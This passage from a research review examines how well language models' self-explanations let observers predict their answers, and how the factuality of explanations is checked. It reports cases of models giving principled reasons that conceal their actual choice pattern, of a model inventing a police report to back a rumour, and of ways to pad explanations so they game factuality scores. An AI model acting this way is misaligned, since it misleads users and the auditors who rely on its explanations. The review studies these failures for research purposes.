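NSG also varied widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. It was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for the car dilemmas. For Gemma 3 12B, it was −30% on the dilemmas, so the simulators would have done considerably better without its explanations.

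Some of the improvement comes from correcting the simulators' tendency to expect the task model to change its answer too often. Without an explanation, they wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, depending on the simulator. With the explanation, this fell to between 12% and 20%. Mayne and colleagues count this correction as a benefit of explanations, which is fair if the explanation shows why a particular change to the input doesn't matter. But any confident defence of the original answer might also make a simulator less likely to predict a change.

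### Misleading explanations

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five simulators make the wrong prediction after reading it. This happened in roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the task model. The definition doesn't require the simulators to have been right before reading the explanation, so some of these explanations may have failed to correct a mistake rather than caused one.

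In one dilemma, a car with failed brakes could continue into a barrier and kill its four male passengers, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that staying on course is generally preferable to swerving into pedestrians. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices and also defended the first with a principle, in its case one against actively causing harm. Neither explanation mentioned gender, and a reader who applied the stated principles to the second version would have wrongly predicted that the models would choose to continue.

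The case looks like a hidden preference for saving women, but each model answered each version only once. A model that considered the options equal and picked one at random would produce the same pattern a quarter of the time. GPT-5.2 described its choice in another dilemma as arbitrary, but here it gave a principle as its reason, so its explanation would be misleading even if it had chosen at random. Asking both versions many times would help distinguish a preference from random choice.

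Mayne and colleagues repeated the questions for two models to find out how much inconsistency lowers the scores in general. They calculated the NSG that a simulator could reach if it always knew the model's most common answer. This limit was 78% for Qwen 3 32B, against a measured score of 36%, and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, against 35%. Most of the gap between the measured score and a perfect one therefore has some other cause, even for Qwen, the less consistent model.

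### Would another model's explanation do as well?

A sensible explanation might help a simulator regardless of which model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They used the three strongest models in each of five families. Average NSG ranged from 30% to 36% across families with the models' own explanations, and from 28% to 33% with the replacements.

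In every family, a model's own explanations helped simulators predict its answers better than another model's explanations did, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 gave as its main reason that she had joined less than two years earlier, while Sonnet emphasized that her salary and position were low for her age and education. In the related record, the employee had more education and had been there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet predicted that she would leave. All five simulators predicted both answers correctly from the models' own explanations, and got both wrong when the explanations were swapped.

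Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves that an outside observer of their answers lacks. The advantage is small but consistent, and it also appears in Gemma 3 models, which don't write out private reasoning before they answer. However, a model could have this advantage without introspection. A model that tends to give great weight to salary will probably mention salary when it defends an answer and rely on it again in the next case, so its explanation would be a good guide to its behaviour even if it had no access to what produced the first answer.

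Swapping in an explanation written by another model preserved between 88% and 95% of the gain, depending on the model family. Most of the benefit to the simulators therefore had nothing to do with self-knowledge and came from content that any capable model could have written in defence of the same answer.

### When people make the predictions

The simulators in these experiments were all language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also used people. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 answered questions from StrategyQA and explained their answers. Of the seven kinds of follow-up question, language models wrote three freely, and the other four each made a particular type of change to the original question, such as replacing a key word, strengthening "some" to "most", adding background facts or reversing an assumption.

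Two language models first acted as judges. Explanations raised the score of the weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, by about 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that of the stronger judge, GPT-4.1, by about 0.15. It made almost no difference whether the task model had explained its answer afterwards or reasoned step by step beforehand.

These gains are large partly because the judges could decline to make a prediction, which Hong and Roth counted as a wrong answer. In one combination, GPT-4 wrote both the step-by-step reasoning and the follow-up questions. With the reasoning, the weaker judge made predictions for 91% of the questions, up from 57% without it, and 88% of its predictions were correct, up from 84%. Its overall accuracy rose from 0.48 to 0.81, mainly because it declined less often. If it had tossed a coin each time instead of declining, its accuracy would have risen from about 0.69 to 0.85,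 about half the reported gain. The same calculation for the stronger judge reduces the gain from 0.15 to 0.07.

The 28 human participants, students and mostly frequent users of language models, predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-ups on 50 questions, first without its explanations and then with them. They had to choose yes or no every time. With the explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, a gain small enough to be due to chance or practice.

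| Follow-up question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Assumption reversed | 36% | 40% |
| Background facts added | 76% | 82% |
| Key word replaced | 76% | 80% |
| Strength of wording changed | 82% | 84% |

The reversed assumptions were the hardest. In one example, GPT-4 had answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley. It explained that the Oscars differ from pins in shape and weight, that they would suffer damage, and that awards are not meant for bowling. The follow-up question was whether the Oscars could replace the pins if someone altered them to the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. A reader can't tell from the explanation which objection was decisive.

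The participants' written comments show other ways explanations failed. One participant, unsure whether a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800, noted that the explanation included the phrase "if all conditions align", but that the follow-up question had changed the conditions. Another read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would answer that police officers are in danger. Hong and Roth cite this as a case where a persuasive detail led someone to abandon a correct prediction. Explanations were most useful when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up question.

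Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help both people and models predict a model's answers, but their data support this much better for models. The clearest effect on people was to make them more confident, and most of that added confidence was unjustified because their accuracy improved so little. People and model judges also agreed on only about 60% of their yes-or-no predictions, so model judges are a poor substitute for people in such tests.

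### Attributions compared with written rationales

A simulator can read any kind of explanation, so the same test can compare feature attributions with rationales. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) made this comparison using 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension data set. Both questions in a pair were about the same passage. Three models with seven or eight billion parameters answered the questions, and GPT-5 mini predicted each model's answer to the second question from the explanation of its answer to the first.

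For the attributions, Hong and Roth used MExGen, a method that perturbs parts of the passage and observes how the output changes. They then put the highest-scoring part into a fixed sentence, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", or asked GPT-4o mini to phrase it more fluently. The table gives the rise, in percentage points, in how often GPT-5 mini predicted the exact answer:

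| Explanation of the first answer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most important sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most important sentence and word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Justification after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten fluently | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

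Attributions to whole sentences were much more useful than the models' own justifications, but less useful than their step-by-step reasoning. Attributions to single words were useless, probably because a word out of context shows little about how a model processes a passage. Rewriting the attributions as fluent text removed most of the benefit, perhaps because the rewriter compressed the evidence into one short sentence.

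Step-by-step reasoning doesn't always have such a large advantage. The January study found almost none, and Mayne and colleagues found that for the Qwen 3 models, explanations written for the user were more helpful than the models' private reasoning. They suggest that the simulators had trouble finding the relevant parts of the reasoning, which averaged 722 words, compared with 135 for the explanations.

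In the June study, the reasoning may have helped by describing the passage. One follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. After reading this, GPT-5 mini correctly predicted that the task model would find no answer. It could have learned the same fact by reading the passage more carefully, without learning anything about the task model.

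Another result supports this interpretation. Llama's reasoning raised the accuracy of predictions about Llama by 24.0 points, but it also raised accuracy for the other two models by an average of 18.2 points. Hong and Roth therefore attribute most of the benefit to information about the task and a smaller part to information about the particular model.

Another experiment used a different kind of simulator, a smaller student model trained to imitate the task model. One version learned from the task model's answers alone and another from its answers and explanations. Only step-by-step reasoning consistently made the student a better imitator. The student's gains from the attributions had a weak or negative rank correlation with GPT-5 mini's. Each correlation is based on only six pairs of scores, so the exact values mean little, but evidently an attribution can help a model that reads it once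 without helping a model that trains on it.

### Simulators that bypass the explanation

A language model may already know enough about a task to predict another model's answers without seeing an explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) examined this possibility. The task models were classifiers that sorted texts, for example biographies by the subject's occupation, news stories by topic or comments by emotion. Four language models with up to 15 billion parameters served as simulators, which tried to predict the classifiers' answers.

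The simulators first saw examples of a classifier's predictions with explanations, then predicted its output for new texts. Some explanations were attributions or rationales. Others were concept-based, describing the classifier's internal activity as a set of themes, each represented by typical words.

In the simplest condition, a simulator received only a description of the task and the class names, without explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour. It still scored above 0.7 on several data sets. Poché and colleagues chose the test texts to make the classifier wrong on half of them, so a simulator that always gave the correct answer would score only 0.5. To reach 0.7, a simulator had to reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Presumably, some of the texts were ambiguous or had questionable labels, and both models classified them the same way.

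Explanations usually changed the predictions little. They helped slightly with three of the four simulators but generally did not help with Llama 3.1 8B. The quality of the explanations also seemed to matter little. For a classifier that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method represented the dentist class by themes such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another gave "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against that class. The average score was 0.712 with both methods. When Poché and colleagues explicitly told the simulators to imitate the classifier, scores generally fell.

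These results suggest that the simulators mostly solved the classification task themselves. The simulators didn't necessarily ignore the explanations, which may have contained little new information. The benefit of the explanations was clearest where the task was hard, such as in telling anger from annoyance.

Evaluators can block the shortcut by hiding the class names. The simulator must then choose between labels such as "Class_0" and "Class_1", and infer their meanings from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues showed that this creates another shortcut. Their classes-as-concepts baseline explains each prediction by naming the predicted class. If the classifier predicts "surgeon", the explanation is the concept "surgeon". This reveals what Class_0 means, so the simulator can identify the surgeons itself, even though the explanation gives no information about how the classifier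 recognises them.

With class names hidden, this baseline beat every real concept-based method. This is a form of label leakage. Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't fully prevent it, because "operating theatre" would reveal the hidden class almost as well as "surgeon". A good score in this test therefore doesn't show that a method reveals anything about the classifier.

### Could shortcuts explain the positive results?

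The gains that Mayne and colleagues report can't come from the most direct shortcut, an explanation that reveals a hidden label, because the simulator sees the class names and the original answer with or without the explanation. A simulator that knows the task well will predict better in both conditions, and NSG measures only the difference between them.

Poché and colleagues also compared results with and without explanations, and found much smaller effects than Mayne and colleagues did. Differences in design could explain this. In Poché and colleagues' test, the simulator saw explanations of earlier examples and had to generalise from them to unrelated texts, whereas Mayne and colleagues gave it an explanation of a nearly identical case. Most of Mayne and colleagues' questions were also hard to answer correctly from the description alone. The task models' average accuracy on the six data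 sets with known answers ranged from 39% to about 67%, so a simulator that predicted the correct answer would often have been wrong about the model's answer. Poché and colleagues recommend difficult tasks and several simulators, and Mayne and colleagues' study of 18 models used both.

They also recommend a baseline that exposes empty explanations, and the positive results are weaker on this point. The swapped explanations, the closest equivalent, preserved about nine-tenths of the gain. An even simpler baseline would be a stock sentence such as "Small changes to this record would not alter my answer." Since the simulators predicted too many changes, such a sentence might raise their accuracy considerably while revealing nothing about the individual case. If it did, the gain from real explanations would have to be measured against that higher accuracy.

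Judges can use shortcuts more easily in the June comparison, because an explanation of the answer to one question about a passage can contain the answer to another. In January, much of the judges' improvement came from being more willing to guess. The best evidence that explanations carry information about a particular model is therefore that a model's own explanations help slightly more than other models' explanations do. A shortcut that works with any sensible explanation should help equally in both cases.

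### Faithfulness or usefulness?

Mayne and colleagues present NSG as a measure of faithfulness, because a faithful explanation reveals how a model decides and so should help an observer predict its decisions on similar inputs. Older tests mostly check for obvious failures, such as a model following a planted hint without mentioning it. These failures become rarer as models improve, but NSG can still distinguish better explanations from worse ones. Hong and Roth use the term usefulness instead, and say that an explanation can improve predictions without faithfully describing the model's internal process.

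The second description fits the evidence better. Suppose a model estimates people's incomes from their occupations but cites their education as the reason. Occupation and education are often related, so the explanation will often lead to correct predictions of the model's estimates. Real records make the mistaken explanation harder to detect, because a data set may contain few doctors without degrees. An artificial edit could separate the two features, but it would sometimes describe a person who could not exist.

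An explanation can also be faithful without improving anyone's predictions. If GPT-5.2 did choose at random in one of the dilemmas, its explanation that the choice was arbitrary was faithful, but nobody could use it to predict the next choice. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't assess such explanations, and suggest sampling each answer repeatedly and comparing the proportions.

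The scores depend on the simulator, which is the clearest reason to describe them as measuring usefulness. Whether an explanation matches the process behind an answer can't depend on who reads it. The same kinds of explanation raised accuracy by 11 to 12 points for the three weaker simulators, but by only about 5 points for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The difference remains after dividing by the possible improvement, which gives an NSG of about 33% to 36% for the weaker simulators and 23% to 24% for the stronger ones, although these figures come from samples of different sizes. The simulators largely agreed on which models explained themselves better, so the rankings are more trustworthy than the scores.

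Even the way an explanation is presented can affect how useful it is. In the June study, adding an important word to the most important sentence roughly halved the gain for Llama. The longer explanation contained everything in the shorter one, so it would be at least as informative to an ideal reader, but it was less useful to GPT-5 mini.

Usefulness to a particular simulator may be the right thing to measure when choosing an explanation method, provided that the simulator resembles the intended user. It is less suitable for detecting deception, because NSG is an average, and Mayne and colleagues caution that it may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. If a loan model explained its ordinary decisions well but rejected one applicant in a thousand for a reason it never mentioned, its NSG would hardly change.

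## What does it mean for an explanation to be factual?

An explanation can help someone predict a model's answers even if what it states is false. To find out whether it is factual, an evaluator has to compare it with something besides the answer, and researchers differ on what that should be. A reader can take an explanation to make four different claims:

- **Truth:** its statements are true of the world.
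- **Groundedness:** its statements agree with the text that the model received, such as a document or a medical record.
- **Support:** its statements, if true, would be a good reason for the answer.
- **Faithfulness:** its statements describe what actually led the model to the answer.

Factuality has two forms, truth and groundedness. Support and faithfulness are separate properties, though people often mean all four when they call an explanation correct. The table shows how the four apply to the mushroom example, where the model answered "refrigerator" only because of the word "fresh". The last row is for a hypothetical case where the model instead answered from the false belief that refrigerators remove oxygen.

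| Explanation | True? | Grounded in the question? | Supports the answer? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: cold slows microbes | Yes | The question doesn't mention it | Yes | No |
| C: no oxygen | No | The question doesn't mention it | Yes, if it were true | No |
| D: the word "fresh" | Yes, about the model | Yes, the word is there | No | Yes |
| C, from a model with the false belief | No | The question doesn't mention it | Yes, if it were true | Yes |

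Published results are hard to compare because researchers use different names for these properties. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that "faithfulness" most commonly means logical consistency with the question and the earlier steps, while other researchers use it to mean an accurate account of the model's internal process. Researchers can therefore report faithful explanations without having investigated the model's internal process. *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) uses "factuality" for groundedness alone and "consistency" for support.

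### Truth and groundedness

One of Ye and Durrett's tests used an adversarial version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. Each question came with two genuine paragraphs and two decoys. One decoy falsely states that the Australian comedian Tim Minchin was President of the United States and died in 1875. An explanation that repeated this would count as factual under their definition. The definition makes sense for a reading test, but it would mislead anyone who took "factual" to mean true.

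*From XAI to Stories* (2026), a study of explanations written by language models, similarly instructs raters to judge factual accuracy only against the information provided. If a clerk had entered a loan applicant's income wrongly, an explanation that repeated the wrong figure could still get full marks for accuracy.

A statement can also be true but ungrounded. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) treats a plausible finding about a patient as unsupported if the record doesn't document it. For example, a model might explain a diagnosis of pneumonia by mentioning a fever that isn't in the patient's record. The patient may well have had a fever, but the model had no evidence of it. A doctor therefore needs to check claims about the patient against the record, whereas a general claim, such as that pneumonia often causes fever, only has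 to be medically correct.

The rubric includes both checks but combines the results in one score from 1 to 5. A score of 2 can mean either significant factual errors or plausible fabrications, which need different remedies. Jiang and colleagues suggest counting unsupported claims separately where necessary. They have not yet tested whether raters using the rubric agree with each other.

Groundedness can also conflict with informativeness. An explanation that only repeats the supplied text is grounded, but it gives no new facts to someone who has read that text. B is useful because it adds a fact about microbes that isn't in the question. Explanations in e-SNLI, for example, often rely on outside common sense. Ye and Durrett reported no factuality score for that data set because the explanations were hard to ground in the input or to judge as true or false.

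### A false explanation can be faithful

When the model with the false belief gives explanation C, it makes a false claim about refrigerators and implies a true claim about itself, that this belief is why it chose the answer. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction for step-by-step reasoning. They call a trace faithful if it reflects the information the model relied on, and valid if its steps are correct and consistent with one another, so a trace can be faithful without being valid.

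Wang describes a similar case with models that predict people's choices. Such a model's explanation might be accurate about its computation and still be wrong about why the people chose as they did.

The false belief can also come from the user. If the question asserts that refrigerators remove oxygen and the model relies on this, C is grounded and faithful but false. *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025) studies how models handle misinformation in mathematics problems. Its three annotators separately labelled whether the final answer was correct, whether the model followed the misinformation, and whether any correction it offered was factual.

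Checking explanation C against food science can't show whether it is faithful or invented, because the sentence is the same in both cases. An evaluator has to change something and observe the model's response, for example by adding to the question that a refrigerator contains ordinary air. The model with the false belief may then choose another place, while the model that reacts to "fresh" should still answer "refrigerator".

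*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) turns this kind of test into a measure. For each change to the input, it records two values:

- influence, I = 1 if the change alters the model's answer, and 0 otherwise
- mention, M = 1 if the model's new explanation cites the change, and 0 otherwise

The score is the correlation between I and M over the whole data set. It is high if the model mentions the changes that affect its answers and leaves out those that don't. The score doesn't depend on whether the explanations are true, so a model could get a perfect score while explaining false beliefs.

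### What learners and auditors need

Someone who wants to know how to store mushrooms needs truth and support. B provides both, and it doesn't matter to this reader that the model never used the fact. C is harmful whichever model wrote it, because a reader who believed it might store mushrooms in an airtight jar in a warm cupboard.

An auditor needs faithfulness above all. If a model actually relies on the false claim that refrigerators remove oxygen, explanation C exposes the error. The auditor can then predict that the model will also recommend a refrigerator for keeping steel wool from rusting, and can look for the source of the error in the training data. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests explanations by this kind of prediction, and its test would rightly give C credit. If the same model gave explanation B, the auditor would learn a true fact about microbes but miss the error.

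Training a model's explanations for one kind of reader can therefore make them worse for the other. If a developer rewards true statements in the explanations but does not correct the belief behind the model's answers, the model might learn to write B instead of C, which would make its explanations more factual but less faithful. An explanation would serve both readers better if it attributed the belief to the model and corrected it, as in "The model relied on the claim that refrigerators remove oxygen, which is false."

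### What human raters found

Early studies showed that true explanations may give little support to the answer. In the study by Wiegreffe and colleagues, crowdworkers gave GPT-3's explanations nearly full marks for factuality and also rated how well each one supported the answer. On a scale whose lowest rating was −1, support averaged 0.5 for commonsense questions and −0.1 for questions about whether one sentence follows from another. GPT-3's explanations on the second task were therefore mostly true but did not, on average, help to justify the correct answer.

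Wiegreffe and colleagues gave GPT-3 the correct answers because, in pilot studies, they had found it hard to judge explanations fairly when they disagreed with the answer. They also found that GPT-3 could write competitive explanations of correct answers to questions it got wrong on its own. Even if true and well argued, those explanations could not describe the reasons for GPT-3's own answers.

In a much larger study, *CANDY*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had eleven language models reach and explain their own verdicts on 2,000 claims each from Chinese rumour-refutation websites. Two annotators compared each of the 22,000 explanations with the published evidence, and a third settled disagreements. The annotators' agreement was substantial, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

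The annotators found flaws in 4,891 explanations, or 22%. Of these, 3,043 contained fabricated facts or contradicted real ones. For example, one model accepted a false rumour that a butcher had killed 12 people in Jilin Province, and invented a police report and confirmation from the local government to support it. The phrasing of the claims may have encouraged such fabrication. When Guo and colleagues rephrased some claims as questions, GPT-4o's fabrication rate fell to 14% on claims that had previously caused errors.

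Other recent checks gave very different results. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) had language models mark passages in texts and give a reason for each mark. Human judges, who did not know the source of the annotations, found 49.5% of the marks and 50.5% of the reasons correct. They found 45.3% of a sample of 108 marks by human annotators correct, so the task itself was hard. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) reports extremely low rates of hallucination in medical rationales written by language models. An AI judge checked a subset of the rationales, and three people then reviewed some of that subset.

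These figures don't give a general error rate for explanations. Guo and colleagues deliberately included thousands of rumours, which make a model more likely to invent evidence, while the rationales in *Beyond Memorization* were meant to be accurate so that they could be used to update models' medical knowledge. The models in *CANDY*, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are also several generations old.

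### Does a right answer mean a true explanation?

If a model's answer is wrong, either its explanation contains a false statement or the explanation doesn't logically imply the answer. Ye and Durrett give an example of the second case, in which a model was asked whether George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson was older. It correctly stated that Atzerodt was born in 1835 and Johnson in 1808, then answered "George Atzerodt".

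Everyday explanations nearly always leave some gap between the reason and the answer. "Mushrooms spoil quickly at room temperature" is true, but it supports the answer "freezer" about as well as "refrigerator". A correct answer is even less of a guarantee that the explanation is true, since a model can guess correctly and invent the reason.

Ye and Durrett measured how often groundedness and correct answers went together. Besides HotpotQA, they used 250 artificial questions about invented people, such as who hangs out with a student, where a program could check every explanation against the text. They judged the HotpotQA explanations by hand. Their percentages for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, imply the following counts:

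| Questions | Explanation | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people, answer first | Grounded | 120 | 9 | 93% |
| Invented people, answer first | Not grounded | 17 | 104 | 14% |
| HotpotQA, explanation first | Grounded | 152 | 47 | 76% |
| HotpotQA, explanation first | Not grounded | 3 | 48 | 6% |

An ungrounded explanation was strong evidence that the answer was wrong, but a grounded one was weaker evidence that it was right. On HotpotQA, about half of the wrong answers (47) came with grounded explanations. Ye and Durrett judged that only 22 of all the explanations failed to support their answers, so at least 25 of these 47 did support them. Some may have relied on decoy paragraphs, which would make them grounded without being true.

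How often groundedness matched correctness also depended on whether InstructGPT wrote the answer or the explanation first. On the questions about invented people, the two matched 89.6% of the time when it answered first, but only 66.5% when it explained first. Assuming that every answer was correct would have been right 58.4% of the time.

Even so, checking whether explanations were grounded was useful. For the artificial questions, Ye and Durrett went through the model's five most likely answers and chose the first with a grounded explanation. This raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%. Support for the answer was a much poorer guide to accuracy, because the model's explanations nearly always supported its answers. On e-SNLI, 98.8% of explanations did, but only 62% of the answers were right.

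*CANDY* shows the same pattern with newer models:

| Flaw in the explanation | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 132 | 1,571 |
| Contradicts real facts | 71 | 1,269 |
| Overgeneralised reasoning | 58 | 658 |
| Too little information | 27 | 424 |
| Contradicts the supplied claim | 68 | 294 |
| Contradicts itself | 72 | 242 |
| Ignores the instructions | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 428 | 4,463 |

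Of the 4,891 flawed explanations in Guo and colleagues' study, 91.2% accompanied wrong verdicts and 8.8% accompanied right ones. Guo and colleagues describe these figures as the shares of wrong and right verdicts that came with flawed explanations. Those shares would be about 80% and 3% if the models judged about three-quarters of the claims correctly, roughly as they did in the main test.

Even this contrast is partly due to the task. An explanation that defends a false rumour will usually assert that the rumour is true, so it repeats the verdict's error. Annotators may also have looked harder for flaws when they knew the verdict was wrong, which is a bias that Wiegreffe and colleagues had tried to avoid.

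In mathematics, correct answers often come with false steps. Lee and Hockenmaier cite ProcessBench, which tests whether models can find errors in solutions. On its olympiad-level problems, the rate of flawed reasoning with correct answers reached 51.8%. *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes flawed medical reasoning that led to a correct answer, and partly correct reasoning by Llama 3.3 70B that led to a wrong one.

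The answers a study includes can therefore distort its results about explanations. Wiegreffe and colleagues warn that studies limited to correct answers may overestimate explanation quality. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) keeps explanations of both right and wrong answers so that they can be compared. In *MedGuideX* (2026), physicians instead compared two models' rationales on 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly, without knowing which model wrote which. This prevents a wrong diagnosis from influencing the comparison, but the physicians stated an overall preference, which could reflect completeness or style as well as truth.

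### Why an invented reason can score well

REV, from Chen and colleagues, does not measure whether a rationale is true, so a false one can outscore a true one. Suppose the evaluator gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.60 from the vacuous sentence alone, 0.80 when given B and 0.90 when given C. B then scores log(0.80/0.60), or 0.29 nats, and C scores 0.41. These probabilities are invented, but C could plausibly score higher because it mentions the refrigerator and B does not.

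If a developer generated many rationales for each answer and kept the one with the highest score, the selection could favour invented reasons, because they can include whatever makes the answer look most likely without having to fit the facts. The risk is greatest when the answer is wrong, because true statements can't logically imply a wrong answer. A rationale that makes a wrong answer look certain must contain either a falsehood or a gap in reasoning that the evaluator overlooks.

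Chen and colleagues found a similar result when they added random noise to the numerical representations of the words in ECQA questions. As the noise increased, T5 made more mistakes but could still write reasonable-sounding rationales for its wrong answers. When T5 answered first and then explained, the average REV score did not drop until the noise became severe. RQ, which compares the evaluator's prediction with the correct answer, reflected the errors, but it would not have detected a false reason for a right answer, such as C.

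## How can the truth of an explanation be checked?

To detect a false reason for a right answer, an evaluator has to compare the explanation with outside evidence. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Split the explanation into single claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "it" with "the refrigerator".
3. Retrieve evidence about the claim from a supplied document, an encyclopedia or the web.
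4. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim.
5. Combine the judgments into one score.

### FActScore and the mushroom example

Most later methods follow the pattern that Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set for biographies. They had InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which can search the web, write about 183 people. Annotators corrected an automatic split of each biography into claims, and other annotators checked the claims against Wikipedia. The score of one text is

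FActScore = number of claims that the source supports / number of claims

A model's score is the average over the biographies it wrote, so refusals don't count. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI scored only 71.5%, even though it could search for information. PerplexityAI gave citations for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so a citation did not indicate that a sentence was accurate. Splitting sentences into separate claims mattered because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

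The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, makes the same assumptions. They fit biographies fairly well but explanations less well, because an explanation often depends on one crucial claim.

Explanation C from the mushroom example, "A refrigerator removes all oxygen from the air around the mushrooms", contains one claim. It has to be reworded to make sense on its own, as something like "A household refrigerator removes all oxygen from the air around mushrooms stored in it." A search might find a description of how refrigerators work and a review explaining that the oxygen level around stored mushrooms depends on the packaging film. This evidence contradicts the claim, so C scores 0/1, or 0. B contains two claims, that microbes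 spoil mushrooms and that cold slows them. Research on mushroom storage supports both, so B scores 2/2, or 1.

The procedure therefore separates B from C, but it checks only what C states. Because C is given as a reason for the answer "refrigerator", it also implies that the lack of oxygen keeps the mushrooms fresh. This implied claim will not be checked if the first step extracts only explicit statements.

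### Padding a false explanation with truths

Because the score is the proportion of claims that the source supports, adding true claims can raise it even when the reason given for the answer is false. Suppose a model writes, "Mushrooms are fungi. People eat mushrooms. A refrigerator is an appliance. Refrigerators use electricity. A refrigerator removes all oxygen from the air around the mushrooms." The source supports the first four claims, so the explanation scores 0.8. The last claim is false and would score 0 on its own, but it is the only reason given for the answer.

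*Core* (2024) describes two versions of this trick: adding trivial facts and repeating safe ones. For example, a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by stating ten times that he is human. It proposes counting only informative and unique claims, which would return the padded version of C to 0. But adding "Mushrooms respire faster at 20 °C than at 5 °C" to C would still raise the score to 0.5, because that claim is neither trivial nor repetitive.

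Another remedy is to give the whole explanation the score of its worst claim, so padding can't raise the score. The judge's mistakes then affect the score much more. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject an entirely true explanation with 20 claims 64% of the time. The rule also treats a long explanation with one wrong date like one that is entirely made up.

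People's judgments are often closer to an average. *Averaging Bias* (2026) examines summary sentences that annotators labelled as faithful to their source. Five automatic judges unanimously found an unsupported claim in 13.9% of these sentences in one data set and 9.8% in another. A manual review of 20 such sentences confirmed the error in nine. The annotators apparently overlooked or forgave a wrong detail in an otherwise accurate sentence. A metric that averages can match their labels by making the same mistake, so its agreement with people is a weak argument for averaging.

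For explanations, it would make more sense to weight claims by how much the answer depends on them. An error about oxygen ruins C, while an error about the year someone invented the refrigerator would hardly matter.

### How accurate is each step?

Language models now split text into claims quite reliably. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 texts. Only one claim misstated the text, and the model missed three claims. Another 13 (3.2%) made no sense without their context.

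Context can also change whether a claim is true. "Cold keeps mushrooms fresh" is too strong if the original sentence said "for a few days". *TriQua* (2026) attaches such qualifiers to the extracted facts. Two judge models flagged misused qualifiers in 1.1% to 2.2% of the facts that had them, although their labels for the type of error often differed.

FActScore's successors differ mostly in how they find evidence. As *ElementCheck* (2026) describes them, SAFE runs web searches for each fact, and VeriScore first sets aside unverifiable statements. VeriFastScore saves time by training one model to extract and verify all the claims almost at once, and FaStFact saves time by searching less when the model is confident about a claim. That shortcut could miss a common misconception if the model is confident about it.

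The choice of evidence also determines which kind of factuality the score measures. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) runs four of these methods with GPT-5.4 and checks each claim against both the document being summarised and the web. A true claim could therefore pass even if it isn't in the document, so the score can't show whether the document supports the summary.

Judging whether claims are true is harder than splitting an explanation into claims, even for experts. In *NewsBench* (2026), which evaluates news reporting by AI, experts judged whether claims were factual, and their agreement was only 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to Fleiss' kappa. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Experts could agree on the evidence and still disagree about whether it justified the word "most". Most of the disagreements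 were similarly about how strictly to apply the standard.

Errors in the reference labels make it hard to tell how good the best verifiers are. *DeepFact* (2026), which tests the factuality of AI research reports, estimates that its verifier judged 178 of 188 claims correctly, or 94.7%, once experts had revised the labels. This estimate is extrapolated from a sample of contested cases and is probably somewhat too high, because nobody would have contested a case where the verifier and the original label made the same mistake. On another data set, the verifier disagreed with 90 of 200 labels, but 14 of those 90 were for sentences such as hedges and generic advice, which arguably shouldn't have had a label at all.

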